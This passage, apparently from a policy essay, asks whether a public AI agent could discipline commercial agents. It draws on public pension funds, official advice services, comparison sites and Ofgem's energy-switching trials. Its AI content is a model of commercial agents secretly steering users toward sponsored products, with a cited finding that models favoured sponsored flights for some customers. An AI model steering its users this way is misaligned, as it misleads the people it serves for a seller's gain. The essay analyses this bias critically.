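The risk of market segmentation and the importance of quality both carry over to AI advisors. Unlike with a public pharmacy, nobody has to travel to a public agent or wait for it to open. It could reach far more than 4 percent of the market if it were good enough and people knew about it.

A public AI agent would have a smaller cost advantage than public pharmacies have. Atal and colleagues attribute the pharmacies' low prices to their bargaining power with manufacturers and to the large profits that private firms were making. A public agent could do without profit, but it might have to rent its model from the same few developers as everyone else, and there is no obvious reason it would get a better price.

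Agents can also treat each user differently, while a pharmacy generally charges everyone the same. The models that Wu and colleagues tested already recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers with prestigious jobs. In the steering model, a company that could tell its users apart would steer attentive ones by £15 and captive ones by £40. The public agent would then neither help nor harm captive users, whereas it can harm them when the company has to steer everyone equally.

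The biggest difference is that many commercial agents are free. Shoppers in Chile and Mexico could see that the public price was a third of the private one. A public agent can't undercut a price of zero, so it would have to compete on the quality of its advice and on its lack of bias, which is harder to see than a price. Pension saving may be a closer comparison, because many savers don't look closely at fees. Mexico and Uruguay both have public pension funds that compete with private ones.

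The steering model can include this by assuming that attentive users notice only a fraction v of what steering costs them. They leave when the part they notice exceeds £15, so the company can steer them by up to £15 / v. If they notice half, the limit doubles to £30. If they notice three-eighths or less, it reaches £40, and the public agent no longer restrains the company, however many users are free to leave. Improving the public agent would help by reducing the £15, and making steering easier to see would help by raising v.

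## What public pension funds have done to private ones

Pension saving shares several problems with the market for AI agents. Savers are inattentive, they find it hard to work out what a fee will cost them by the time they retire, and many take advice from salespeople who work for the firms that run the funds.

The law often requires people to save for a pension, which is not the case with using AI agents, so someone has to decide where the money goes when a worker doesn't choose a fund. A government can therefore make a cheap public fund the default rather than just an option.

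A public pension fund can protect its own savers by charging them less, and it can discipline private funds if competition makes them treat their savers better. A public agent meant to check commercial agents has to do both, but the evidence from pensions is much stronger for protection than for discipline.

### Mexico's sales agents

Mexico moved its workers' pensions into individual accounts in 1997 and let each worker choose among 17 private managers. A year after the launch, managers kept an average of 23 pesos of every 100 that workers paid in, according to *Sales Force and Competition in Financial Product Markets* (Hastings, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2013). Many also took a percentage of the balance every year. These fees were high for a market that looked competitive on paper. No manager could hold more than a fifth of it, and strict investment rules meant that all of them held mostly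 government bonds and earned similar returns, so they differed mainly in their fees.

The managers employed more than 90,000 sales agents, and a worker could join a manager only by signing up with one of its agents. Hastings and colleagues obtained one manager's training materials, which covered how to build relationships and appeal to people's hopes and fears, but not fees. None of the former agents they interviewed reported ever explaining how to calculate a price. Santander had the most agents and the second-largest share of accounts. Santander, Banamex and Bancomer each took 1.7 percent of a worker's pay, about a quarter of the contribution. Of the three, only Santander also charged 1 percent of the balance each year.

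No manager was cheapest for everyone, because some charged mainly on contributions and others on balances. Two similar workers with different savings histories could therefore face different costs at the same firm, and the researchers used these differences to estimate how strongly workers responded to cost. Workers responded less to cost in places with more agents per saver, especially if they were low-paid. Agents also made people more likely to choose the agent's own firm, whatever it charged. Firms did not place their agents at random, so part of the analysis relies on workers' neighbours, since someone who lived among people a firm wanted to recruit would meet more of its agents.

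If agents had not influenced workers' preferences, workers would have chosen managers that cost them 17 percent less in total. Managers would then have had to cut their fees to win such careful customers, and total costs would have fallen by 62 percent.

### A cheap government fund in a market full of salespeople

Hastings and colleagues also simulated a low-fee government competitor. They chose XXI, a small manager that shared its brand with the social security administration, and assumed it charged nothing on contributions and 0.1 percent a year on balances. The result depended on the regulator's cap on other managers' fees, so they tried two caps.

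| Simulated change | Total costs, all workers | Total costs, low-income workers |
|---|---|---|
| Government competitor; fees limited to 2% of pay and 2% of balances | −1.8% | +11.8% |
| Government competitor; fees limited to 3.2% of pay and 5% of balances | +7.6% | +20.0% |
| The least price-sensitive quarter of workers become more sensitive | −33.9% | −26.4% |
| Both a government competitor and more sensitive workers | −38.5% | −22.1% |
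| Both, and agents have no influence on preferences | −73.5% | −60.0% |

On its own, the government competitor did almost nothing for the average worker and harmed poorer ones. Although it was by far the cheapest, its market share rose only from under 3 percent to about 6 percent. Under the tighter fee limit, the other managers raised their fees to the maximum, and only the limit kept total costs from rising. Under the looser limit, about a fifth of managers charged the maximum and relied on customers who hardly noticed fees. Chile's private pharmacies responded to public ones similarly but far more mildly.

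This is why Hastings and colleagues consider it necessary to change how customers choose. When the quarter of workers least sensitive to cost become more sensitive to it, too few customers would stay despite higher fees for managers to profit from raising them. Adding the government competitor then lowers average costs a little further, though low-paid workers gain less than they would without the competitor.

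Some evidence suggests that governments can make savers more sensitive to fees. From 2005, Mexico's regulator made agents show customers a standard table of fees and have them sign to confirm they had read it. Customers' sensitivity to the published fee index rose at least fourfold. But the index is useful only as far as it reflects what they will actually pay.

The simulation may understate what public competition can achieve. It holds the number of sales agents fixed, and XXI had about 2,500 to Santander's 12,000 in a market that workers could enter only through an agent. A public fund that recruited as hard as its rivals might have won more customers. Still, many public services are poorly advertised, and a public AI agent that few people had heard of would be in much the same position as XXI.

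The researchers also calculated that if the government made every manager charge 0.75 percent of balances and nothing on contributions, costs would fall by about 75 percent, slightly more than with the other three changes combined.

### Uruguay's state-owned fund manager

Mexico's low-fee government competitor existed only in a simulation, but Uruguay has had a real one since 1996. Three state institutions own it, and it competes with three private firms under the same rules. *Regulation by Public Options* (Blanchard, Fleitas and González Valdenegro, 2026) studies this market using monthly records on a sample of about 125,000 workers from 1996 to 2020.

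After a change of government in 2005, the state firm's owners had it lower its fees as long as it still earned them a minimum return. By 2014 it had halved its fee. The private firms cut theirs only slightly, and in 2014–17 they charged 1.94 percent of pay on average, while the state firm charged 0.80 percent. At every wage level, a worker could expect to retire with more money from the state firm than from even the private firm with the best returns. Yet few savers reconsidered their choice of firm. Only about 0.3 percent switched each year, and almost all of them moved to the state firm, so those who did reconsider generally knew which firm was better.

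In Blanchard and colleagues' model, a firm has to charge new and existing customers the same fee. A low fee attracts workers who are just starting to save, while a high one earns more from existing customers, who rarely leave. Private firms maximize profit alone. The state firm also puts weight on its customers' savings, and the researchers infer how much from its fees. This requires them to assume what it costs the state firm to enrol a worker, and they use the figure for the least efficient private firm.

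They then simulated several changes. The savings in the table are what an average worker would have after 40 years.

| Scenario | Private firms' fee (% of pay) | State firm's fee (% of pay) | Savings with a private firm | Savings with the state firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed, 2014–17 | 1.94 | 0.80 | $40,750 | $44,600 |
| State firm privatised | 2.10 | 2.20 | $40,080 | $39,360 |
| State firm charges nothing | 2.03 | 0 | $40,270 | $47,560 |
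| As observed in 2020, with a legal cap on fees | 0.99 | 0.66 | $44,270 | $45,130 |

Privatising the state firm would raise average fees by 44 percent and cut expected savings by 6.7 percent. The state firm's own customers would lose most, as their fee would rise by 175 percent according to the paper's table, or 150 percent according to its text. Private firms would raise their fees by 8 percent. The state firm has about 40 percent of savers. Weighted by that share, roughly 85 percent of the rise in the average fee would fall on its former customers, so most of the state firm's benefit comes from protecting its own customers rather than from holding down private fees.

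Even the 8 percent may overstate how much the state firm holds down the other firms' fees. The researchers introduced privatisation in steps. When they gave the state firm a pure profit motive but let it keep its existing customers, the private firms' average fee fell slightly, to 1.90 percent. It rose to 2.11 percent only after they divided those customers equally among all four firms, which gave the private firms more customers who were unlikely to leave. The increase seems to come largely from an assumption about who would get the state firm's customers, and less from the loss of a cheap competitor.

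Cutting the state firm's fees further would not help the private firms' customers either. If the state firm charged nothing, more high earners would move to it, and the private firms would charge their remaining customers more. Low-paid workers among those customers would lose the most.

The legal cap did far better. Since 2020, no firm has been allowed to charge more than one and a half times the lowest fee in the market. Private firms' fees fell by about half, to exactly that limit, and low-paid workers gained most. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that regulating prices directly works better than competition from a public firm. That is right but incomplete, because the state firm charges the lowest fee, so its fee determines the cap. Without it, the cap would be one and a half times the cheapest private firm's fee, which would not have restrained anyone much in 2014–17.

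### Where the two studies disagree

The Mexican study finds that a public competitor would barely lower average fees, while the Uruguayan study finds that losing one would raise them by 44 percent. Most of this difference comes from the size of the public fund. The simulated Mexican fund attracted only about 6 percent of savers, whereas Uruguay's state firm serves about 40 percent and employs more than a third of the industry's sales agents. Both studies find that a very cheap public fund leads at least some private firms to charge their remaining customers more, which hurts the poor most.

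They do disagree about changing customers' behaviour. In Uruguay, savers would have to become four times as responsive to fee differences to make up for privatisation, and even then the state firm's former customers would be worse off than before. Blanchard and colleagues think such a large increase is unrealistic. Mexico's fee table did achieve a fourfold increase, but in the weight people give to fees when choosing a manager. The Uruguayan figure is about whether existing customers notice a high fee and reconsider. It is easier to show people a table at the point of sale than to get them to think about their pensions ten years later.

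People's attention matters both when they choose an AI agent and while they use it. A clear notice about commissions might influence which agent they install, but it would help less if that agent started steering them two years later.

### Sweden's default fund

In Uruguay, workers above a certain wage who don't choose a firm within two months go to the cheapest one by default. Since 2014 that has been the state firm, but these workers make up only 10 to 12 percent of new members. Sweden's default covers all workers. Since 2000, part of each worker's pension contribution, equal to 2.5 percent of income, has gone into an individual account, which the worker can divide among up to five funds. If the worker doesn't choose, the money goes to a global fund with low fees run by AP7, a government agency.

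At first the government urged people not to rely on it, running a large advertising campaign for active choice and sending about four million people a booklet comparing 456 funds. Fund companies also advertised heavily. About two-thirds of savers chose their own funds that year. The campaign then faded, and Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More* reports that the share of new savers who made a choice fell from 18 percent in 2001 to 1 percent in 2016.

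These first decisions lasted. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018), in *When Nudges Are Forever*, followed all 7.3 million savers until 2016 and concluded that the effects of the original design "seem to last nearly two decades, if not forever". Both the default and the campaign had lasting effects. In 2010 the government let AP7 borrow heavily to buy more shares, which made the fund much riskier, but only about 300 savers in every million left, according to *The lasting impact of pension nudges* (2018).

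The default, AP7, was a good deal for most people who stayed in it. *Who Feels the Nudge?* (Anderson and Robinson 2018) reports that its equity fund charges 0.12 percent a year, compared with a median of 0.51 percent for all the equity funds on offer. Anderson and Robinson surveyed about 2,500 savers and matched their answers to their accounts. Those who had left the default trailed the Swedish and global stock markets by an average of 1.3 percent a year, after adjusting for how closely their funds followed those markets, and only 21 percent of them kept up. AP7 beat most other funds partly because it was borrowing to buy shares while prices rose, but its borrowing does not explain why the funds these savers chose trailed the market.

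The survey also asked whether a fund's past returns matter more than its fees. Among people who had been through the 2000 campaign, those who strongly agreed were 14 percentage points more likely to have left the default than those who strongly disagreed. People who answered "don't know" tended to stay. So the campaign led savers who wrongly thought they were experts to leave the default, which protected the savers who knew they were not experts.

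### The firms that managed other people's accounts

After the official campaign ended, telemarketing firms began offering to manage savers' choices, typically for 500 to 1,000 kronor a year. These firms are the closest parallel to AI agents in the Swedish case. Customers gave them their PIN codes, and the firms used software to move large numbers of accounts between funds at once. Fund changes rose from about half a million in 2004 to four and a half million in 2009. Complaints about sales methods also rose, and in 2011 the government had the pension agency redesign its website to block the software. Anderson and Robinson report that transactions promptly fell by 75 percent.

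Many of the larger firms then created their own funds, which invested in other funds, and steered customers into them. Most dropped the flat yearly fee, but the new funds cost more than average. A rule meant to control these advisers had pushed them to earn money by selling their own product instead of charging customers a flat fee. Regulators who restrict how commercial AI agents operate could cause a similar change if they ignore how the companies will make money afterwards.

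Allra was among the largest of these firms. By January 2017, more than 120,000 savers had about $2 billion in its funds. Journalists then began to report that its executives had enriched themselves through certain deals. In the first week, 1.4 percent of its savers sold. In March, its auditor, Deloitte, reported the company to the authorities and resigned, and the government barred new savers from joining. A month after Deloitte's report, 32 percent of Allra's savers had left, according to Chicago Booth. If two-thirds of customers stay through a public scandal about their pensions, a company has little to fear from customers who only suspect that its agent favours certain hotels.

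There is little sign that AP7, the default fund, pushed private funds to lower their fees. After 15 years alongside AP7, which charged 0.12 percent, the median equity fund still charged more than four times as much, and regulation had already lowered that fee considerably. Sweden requires fund companies to return about two-thirds of their management fees to savers as discounts, and it has capped the remaining fees since 2015. Private fees might have been even higher without AP7, and some savers chose more expensive funds because they wanted something different. But fund companies had little reason to match AP7's price, because their customers had already decided against AP7 and seldom reconsidered.

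A Swedish official inquiry concluded in 2019 that savers rarely behave like the rational consumers the pension system was designed for. It proposed that the state select the funds on offer and give people simpler choices between the default and the full market. Barr and Diamond (2020), in *Refining the choice architecture in the Swedish Premium Pension*, supported this and recommended that the government reverse its message of 2000 and encourage people to avoid decisions they were unlikely to make well. They warned, however, that officials are better at removing bad funds than at picking ones that will stay good. Sweden tightened its entry rules for funds from 2018 and set up an agency to select funds in 2022.

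### NEST and the British charge cap

Britain has a public pension scheme that competes for employers. In October 2012, the government began requiring employers to enrol most of their workers in a pension, starting with the largest companies. Workers can opt out, but the employer picks the scheme. The government created the National Employment Savings Trust, or NEST, because private providers were reluctant to serve small firms with low-paid staff. NEST must accept any employer that applies.

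NEST takes 1.8 percent of each contribution and then 0.3 percent of the balance every year. The People's Pension, a nonprofit rival, started with a single annual charge of 0.5 percent of the balance. Ignoring investment growth, a contribution costs the same in both after nine years, since 1.8 + 0.3 × 9 = 0.5 × 9. NEST is cheaper for money that stays in longer and more expensive for money that a worker pays in shortly before retiring. But for many of its members, the realistic alternative was no workplace pension, so NEST clearly protected them.

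It is much less clear whether NEST made other schemes cheaper. The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition regulator, found in 2013 that the average yearly charge on new workplace schemes had fallen from 0.79 percent in 2001 to 0.51 percent in 2012. NEST had hardly begun by 2012, although providers knew it was coming. In April 2015 the government capped charges on the default funds of schemes used for automatic enrolment at 0.75 percent. A government survey in 2020 found an average charge of 0.48 percent. The cap, NEST's growth and the arrival of millions of new savers, who made large schemes cheaper to run, overlapped, so the averages can't be used to separate their effects.

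Until April 2017, NEST could not take large contributions or most transfers from other pensions, which limited its appeal to employers with well-paid staff. These restrictions offer a possible test of whether competition from NEST lowered charges. If it did, charges should have fallen first in schemes for low-paid workers, and only after 2017 in schemes for better-paid ones. A fall in both at the same time would suggest that the cap on charges, or something else, was the cause.

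### What a default AI agent could do

Nobody has to use an AI agent, so there is no pool of unassigned users for a government to direct to a public one. The nearest equivalent is the agent that comes with a new phone, which the phone's maker currently chooses. A government could require phones to come with a public agent, or to show a screen for choosing an agent, with the public one used if people skip it. The default would still be weaker than in pensions, because a pension fund invests people's money while they ignore it, but an agent does nothing until somebody asks it to. An agent also should not get access to a person's email or bank account by default.

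A default would still reach the inattentive people an ordinary public option tends to miss. In the steering model, a company that lost enough of its captive users this way would do better to steer less and keep its attentive users. The default could therefore reduce steering by companies as well as protect its own users.

The Swedish evidence suggests that the people who replace a public agent with a commercial one would not necessarily be those who can look after themselves. Many of the people who left Sweden's default fund were confident and mistaken, and advisers sought them out. Companies that earn commission would have the money and the motive to persuade people to replace a public agent, much as Mexico's managers did with their many salespeople.

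The Swedes who chose their own funds in 2000 still had those choices in place 16 years later, long after new savers had gone back to the default. Millions of people have already set up Muse, so a public default introduced in a few years would mostly reach people who had no agent yet. And if people stay with a default whatever happens to it, as they did when AP7 took on more risk, the operator of a public agent would not see users leave when the agent got worse.

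The government could open the default to private agents as well as its own. Uruguay assigns undecided workers to the pension firm with the lowest fee, whoever owns it, and a similar rule could give the default place on phones to any competent agent that takes no money from sellers. Companies would then have a reason to give up commissions. In Uruguay, however, no private firm has cut its fee far enough to win the undecided workers, because it would have had to charge all its existing customers less to gain about a tenth of the new ones. A company that already earns commission from millions of users would face the same choice, and it would probably give up the commission only if the default brought in many more users.

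## Do people use impartial advice and official comparison sites?

People need a reason to choose a public agent that isn't the default. It can't be cheaper than a free commercial agent, so the main reason would be its impartial advice. Governments, brokers and researchers have offered such advice on savings, pensions, insurance and energy. Few people took it unless somebody brought it to them, and those who took it were often not the ones who needed it most.

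### Free advice at a German broker

*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) studied a large German brokerage that offered free advice to randomly chosen customers in 2009. The broker emailed them and then phoned those who did not respond. A computer program worked out a better-diversified portfolio for each customer, and the broker earned no commission on what it recommended. Of the 8,195 customers offered the advice, 385, or about 5 percent, accepted, according to LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*.

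Those who accepted tended to be male, older, richer and more knowledgeable about finance, and to have been with the broker longer. The researchers' own summary, *Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011), reports that customers whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept, although they had the most to gain.

Most of those who accepted the offer did nothing with the advice. More than a third went against it, by buying securities that weren't recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep. The effort involved may have put customers off, but it can't be the whole explanation. Following the advice in full would have meant replacing 75 percent of the average portfolio, and these customers already replaced about 70 percent of their holdings every year. They may not have trusted the advice. LeCompte points out that the offer came just after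 heavy stock market losses, when confidence in brokers was probably low. People who pick their own shares may also be unusually sure of their own judgement. An AI agent could place the trades for them, but they would still have to believe that the trades were a good idea.

Removing a conflict of interest may increase trust. In *Same bank, same clients but different pricing*, Meyer, Loos and colleagues studied a bank that let its brokerage clients pay a flat fee for trading mutual funds. Among clients who had used advice before, those on the flat fee sought more of it, followed more of it and ended up with more efficient portfolios. But only 1.26 percent of clients chose the flat fee.

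### Getting people to Pension Wise

Since 2015, British savers have been largely free to take money out of their pensions from the age of 55. The government set up Pension Wise to explain the options, free of charge, to anyone aged 50 or over with a pension that depends on investments. It does not recommend products. The UK government counted 205,642 Pension Wise appointments and online sessions in 2019–20, more than triple the number in its first year. But according to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the industry, savers had used Pension Wise for only about one in seven of the pensions they began to draw on in 2020–21.

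Better letters only sometimes led more people to contact Pension Wise. Adams and Ernstsone report two trials by the regulator in *Testing retirement communications*. In the first, the new material had no significant effect on contact. In the second, it drew attention to the free appointment, and more people got in touch.

In a later trial, described in Behavioural Insights Team's *The Stronger Nudge* (2020), call handlers at three pension companies explained Pension Wise to customers who phoned about taking out their savings. The handlers then either offered to book an appointment or put the caller through to Pension Wise's booking team. The Money and Pensions Service (2020), which runs Pension Wise, reports that about 11 percent of these customers attended an appointment within six weeks, compared with less than 3 percent of those who got the usual call. Both figures exclude people who had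 taken guidance or advice in the previous year.

The offer roughly quadrupled attendance, but almost nine in ten customers still did not go. The UK government welcomed the trials in its *Government response* to the consultation on the idea, and since June 2022 pension companies have had to make the offer. A similar rule could make commercial AI agents offer a second opinion from a public agent before a large purchase. On this evidence most people would decline it, though more might accept because asking an agent takes seconds, while a Pension Wise appointment takes most of an hour.

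### Choosing a Medicare drug plan

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, subsidises drug insurance that private companies sell. In 2006 a typical member could choose from 40 to 60 plans, and the cheapest depended on which drugs that person took. Members could find their cheapest plan through Medicare's free website and telephone line.

Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison Friction*, tested the quality of this help by hiring actors to ask for it. Staff on the telephone line consistently entered the caller's drugs, found a low-cost plan and offered to enrol the caller. Only nine of the 88 pharmacies the actors visited gave any personalised help. Good impartial advice was therefore available by phone, but only 18 percent of members in a national survey had looked at a personalised comparison.

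The researchers then sent the comparison to people who had not asked for it. The experiment had 406 participants, all patients of a Wisconsin hospital system. One group got a letter with the predicted cost of their current plan, the name and cost of the cheapest plan, how much they would save by switching, and the deadline. The other group got a letter with the address of the website, where they could find the same information. In the first group 28 percent changed plan, compared with 17 percent in the second. The first letter saved its recipients an average of about $100 a year, including those who kept their plan. That was 5 percent of their costs, while moving everyone to the cheapest plan would have saved about 30 percent. The participants were better educated than most older Americans and took more drugs, but those without a college degree saved at least as much as the rest.

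Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) came closer to testing an AI agent in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*. They built an online tool that imported each user's prescriptions from their medical records and estimated what every available plan would cost them. One version listed the plans with these costs and Medicare's quality ratings. Another listed them in the same order but added a score out of 100 and marked the top three plans as "recommended for you". A control group got links to the existing public services.

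| What participants could use | Share who changed plan |
|---|---|
| Links to public services | 28% |
| Costs and quality ratings | About 29% |
| Costs, quality ratings and recommendations | About 36% |

The tiny effect of information alone could easily be due to chance. The recommendations had a clear effect, but the difference between the two versions was only marginally significant. If that difference is real, a score and three highlighted plans influenced people more than a full list of costs did. Recommendations would then be more useful than tables when impartial and more dangerous when biased.

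This is consistent with the large effect of information alone in Wisconsin, because the letter there named one plan and one saving, which made it very nearly a recommendation. The letter also reached people who would not have looked for the information themselves, whereas the Californians in the later experiment had volunteered to use a plan-choosing tool. Even the control group in California changed plan almost three times as often as Medicare members nationally.

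Bundorf and colleagues invited 29,451 patients of a medical group around Palo Alto, one of the richest and most technically skilled areas in the country, and promised a $50 gift certificate. Only 1,185 enrolled, or 4 percent. The invited people who the researchers predicted would respond most to the tool were the least likely to sign up. About a fifth of those who signed up never opened the tool, and these people seldom changed plans anyway.

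Bundorf and colleagues also worry that the score behind the recommendations combined cost and quality in the same way for everybody, so it pushed people with different priorities towards the same choice. Basing the score on what similar customers chose would make it more personal, but would also copy their mistakes. A public agent would also have to decide whose priorities to follow, even if it earned no commission.

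### Official comparison sites

Australia has two government sites for comparing energy plans. The Australian Energy Regulator runs Energy Made Easy, which covers most of the eastern states and South Australia, while the state of Victoria runs Victorian Energy Compare. Users enter their postcode and some details of their energy use, or upload a bill or meter data, and the site ranks the plans by estimated cost. Energy companies have to supply their plans and don't pay commission. In the late 2010s, surveys for the country's energy market commission repeatedly found that few people had heard of the sites.

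In 2018 Victoria introduced an A$50 bonus for households that used its comparison site, and in July 2022 it offered A$250 to every household that did so. Well over a million households claimed the A$250, in a state with fewer than three million. They had to compare plans but did not have to change, so the number of claims is weak evidence of how many found a better deal. The uptake does suggest that a government can get most of a population to try a public service once if it pays enough.

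Norway's Consumer Council, a public body, has run the comparison site Finansportalen since 2008. The site compares products such as mortgages, savings accounts and insurance, and national rules require financial companies to report their prices and terms to it. A similar duty on shops would stop them from hiding their offers from a public agent.

European Union law instead guarantees that a comparison tool exists, whether a public authority or a private company runs it. Under the 2019 electricity directive, each member state must ensure that households have free access to at least one tool for comparing suppliers' offers. The tool must be independent of the suppliers, treat them equally in its search results, and disclose who owns it and how it earns money. At least one tool must cover the whole market. Separate laws set comparable duties for phone and internet contracts and for bank account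 fees. Applied to AI agents, this model would have the state provide an agent only if no private one qualified. However, the electricity directive does not expressly forbid commissions, so an equivalent law for agents would need to be stricter.

The Australian comparison site iSelect shows why ownership and funding matter. It earned commission from energy retailers and told customers it would compare all the plans its partner retailers offered and recommend the most suitable or competitive one. But its contracts limited how many plans each retailer could list, and some cheaper plans were available only through its call centre. In October 2020 the Federal Court ordered iSelect to pay A$8.5 million for misleading consumers between 2016 and 2018. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which brought the case, about 38 percent of people who compared electricity plans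 with iSelect in that period might have found a cheaper one by shopping around or using Energy Made Easy.

The hotel site Trivago went further. It advertised itself as a way to find the cheapest rate, but it ranked offers partly by how much each booking site paid per click. The same commission sued, and the court found in 2020 that the top offer was not the cheapest in about two-thirds of listings. A commercial agent could bias its recommendations in the same way that both companies biased their lists. Free official comparison sites had not stopped iSelect from misleading its customers, some of whom could have found the better plan in minutes.

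### When sellers can see the prices too

Comparison sites might still help people who never use them, if companies cut prices for fear of looking expensive. Two governments have tested this across whole markets and got opposite results.

Chile introduced a petrol price website in some areas before others, and *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compares areas that had the site with areas that did not yet have it. On average, disclosure raised petrol stations' margins by 9 percent. Margins rose least, and in some places fell, where people searched for prices most. These areas also had higher incomes, so the policy hurt poorer drivers more.

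From May 2015, an Israeli law required large supermarket chains to publish the price of every item in every store. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi, in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (2023), compared these prices with prices that the law should not have affected, such as those in exempt shops. Supermarket prices fell by 4 to 5 percent, and the gaps between stores shrank sharply. An earlier version of the study found smaller reductions for products and stores where shoppers had probably compared prices carefully before the law.

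Prices probably rose in Chile because sellers, as well as shoppers, could see them online. A petrol station cuts its price to win customers from its neighbours, but if the neighbours see the cut and match it at once, it wins hardly any. In Luco's theoretical model, the effect depends on the share of drivers who know the prices and how long rivals take to notice a cut.

Suppose a fuel station that cuts its price gains $100 a day for every tenth of local drivers who compare prices, until its neighbours match the cut. If one driver in ten compares prices and the neighbours take three days to respond, the cut earns the station $300. A comparison website might triple the share of drivers who compare but let the neighbours respond in half a day. The same cut would then earn $150, so the station would have less reason to make it. If eight drivers in ten compared prices, the cut would earn $400 even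 if the neighbours responded in half a day.

Israeli supermarkets had more to gain from being cheap. Journalists used the new data to publish surveys of what a basket of groceries cost at each chain, so shoppers could learn which chain was expensive without visiting a comparison site. Cheaper chains quoted the results in their advertisements. Supermarkets also sell thousands of products, while petrol stations sell two or three nearly identical fuels, so it is harder for supermarket chains to keep prices high by watching each other. Two countries are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

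Other evidence from petrol fits the idea that drivers have to see the prices. Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices* describes a study of Italian motorways, where prices fell by one euro cent a litre, about a fifth of the stations' margins, after the government required signs showing fuel prices. Drivers passed these signs whether or not they were looking for a bargain. Erdemli (2025) modelled another fuel market after a transparency policy and found that margins fall as more drivers become informed, but the major brands keep coordinating their prices about as much as before.

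With AI agents, almost every buyer could be informed, which would tend to lower prices. But sellers will also have agents, which could match a rival's price within seconds. A public agent that directed users to cheap sellers without publishing a live list of all prices would give sellers less help in monitoring each other. It would also leave less data for journalists and researchers, whose work seems to have been important in Israel.

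### When the adviser does the switching

The services described so far left people to take the steps needed to act on the advice. Trials by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, suggest how much difference it makes when somebody else takes most of those steps for them. In 2019 about half of British households were on their supplier's default tariff, although the average customer could save more than £300 a year by leaving it. Suppliers kept cheap deals for customers who shopped around and charged the others more, so Parliament capped default tariffs from January 2019.

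*Insights from Ofgem's consumer engagement trials* (Ofgem, 2019) summarises ten trials, nine of them randomised, that Ofgem ran with 1.1 million customers between 2016 and 2019. The information-only letters listed three cheaper tariffs with the personal saving from each, and left the customer to arrange the switch. In the collective-switch trials, customers who had been on a default tariff for at least three years got three letters about one cheaper deal that Ofgem had negotiated. Their supplier had already sent their details to a comparison service, energyhelpline, so to switch they only had to phone or log on, give a name and postcode, and agree.

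| What customers received | Switched without it | Switched with it |
|---|---|---|
| One letter listing three cheaper tariffs, from Ofgem (2017) | 1% | 2.4% |
| The same letter from their supplier (2017) | 1% | 3.4% |
| A letter or email listing three cheaper tariffs, some with a reminder (2018) | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| A letter directing them to a digital switching site (2017, not randomised) | 3% | 5% |
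| Collective switch, letters from Ofgem (2018) | 2.6% | 15% |
| Collective switch, letters from their supplier (2018) | 2.6% | 26.9% |
| Collective switch, second trial (2018) | 3.5% | 24% |
| Collective switch, third trial (2019) | 4.5% | 29.5% |

Among customers who had been on a default tariff for over three years, the information-only letters raised switching by between two and about five percentage points, while the collective switches with letters from the supplier raised it by 20 to 25. Ofgem warns against comparing the trials directly, since they involved different suppliers and market conditions, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

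Doing the work for people was only part of the difference, because the collective switch also came with more letters, a deadline and a special price. Ofgem's *Collective Switch Trials* (2019) partly separates these effects. Some customers in the second and third trials got the same letters and help but no special tariff, and 17.5 percent of them switched in the second trial and 24.5 percent in the third. So the help and repeated letters produced roughly 70 to 80 percent of the increase in switching without the exclusive deal. Among people who had ignored the first letters, 14 percent switched after being sent a second set, compared with 2 percent of those who got nothing more.

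Two of the results raise problems for a public agent. First, letters from Ofgem worked much less well than identical ones from the customer's own supplier, partly because people were more likely to open the supplier's. An official name may therefore attract less attention than advocates hope, and a public agent might reach more people if companies had to tell their customers about it. Second, the people who switched had not looked for an adviser. Ofgem chose them, and their supplier passed on their data unless they objected, which fewer than one in 200 did. A public agent could do as much of the work for people as energyhelpline did, but only after they had installed it and given it access to their accounts.

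That step may be easier than persuading people to seek advice. Few people want a session about their pension, but millions have set up Muse. A public agent that booked appointments and filled in forms well could attract people who don't care about conflicts of interest, and they would get impartial advice too.

Customers also tended to accept the easiest deal. In the second and third trials, about 70 percent of those who switched took the exclusive tariff, although they could usually have found a cheaper one. By default, Energyhelpline's website showed only the tariffs it could switch people to itself, and British comparison services usually earn commission on such switches. Customers who switched in Ofgem's ten trials still saved about £227 a year per person. But people check less when they have less work to do, so an agent that acts for its users can steer them more easily than one that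 only gives them a list.

The effects seem to have lasted for some customers. Utility Week, a trade magazine, reports that Ofgem followed about 49,000 people from the first collective-switch trial for 17 months. Of those who had switched during the trial, 63 percent switched again, a rate 30 percentage points higher than among the rest. People who respond to letters are probably more willing to switch anyway, so the trial may have caused only part of that difference.

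Help of this kind could also protect people who did not respond to it, if it turned enough captive users into attentive ones. In the steering model, a company exploits its captive users if they make up more than 37.5 percent of all users. If half were captive, getting a quarter of these to pay attention would bring the share down to exactly 37.5 percent, and any further fall would make it more profitable for the company to limit its steering. In the energy trials, about a quarter of long-standing default customers switched, though switching once isn't the same as continuing to pay attention.

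Even in the most successful of Ofgem's trials, about 70 percent of customers did not switch. The UK government later consulted on testing opt-out switching, which would automatically move customers to a cheaper deal unless they declined. That would reach nearly everyone, as a pension default does. It would also change people's contracts without their express agreement, and a mistake in choosing the new deal would affect all of them at once.

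## Using a public agent to measure bias in commercial ones

A public agent could serve as a benchmark for measuring bias in commercial agents even if few people install it. Regulators have long judged companies by comparing them with one another, mostly to set prices.

### Yardstick regulation

A regulator that sets a monopoly's price usually starts from the company's own costs. The company then has little reason to cut them, because its price falls when its costs do. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing each company's price on the costs of similar companies instead.

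Suppose four water companies each serve their own region and sell a million units a year at a cost of £10 per unit. One of them could cut its unit cost to £9 by spending £600,000 a year. If its price followed its own costs, it would spend the money and gain nothing. If its price is the average cost of the other three, it still charges £10, so it earns an extra £1 million and keeps £400,000 after the spending. The other three have the same incentive, and once all four have cut their costs, customers pay £9 per unit.

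The regulator also pays each company the average of what the others spend on cutting costs, so that none makes a loss. A company with unit cost c, which spends R(c) to get its cost that low, earns

profit = (c̄ − c) · q(c̄) − R(c) + R̄

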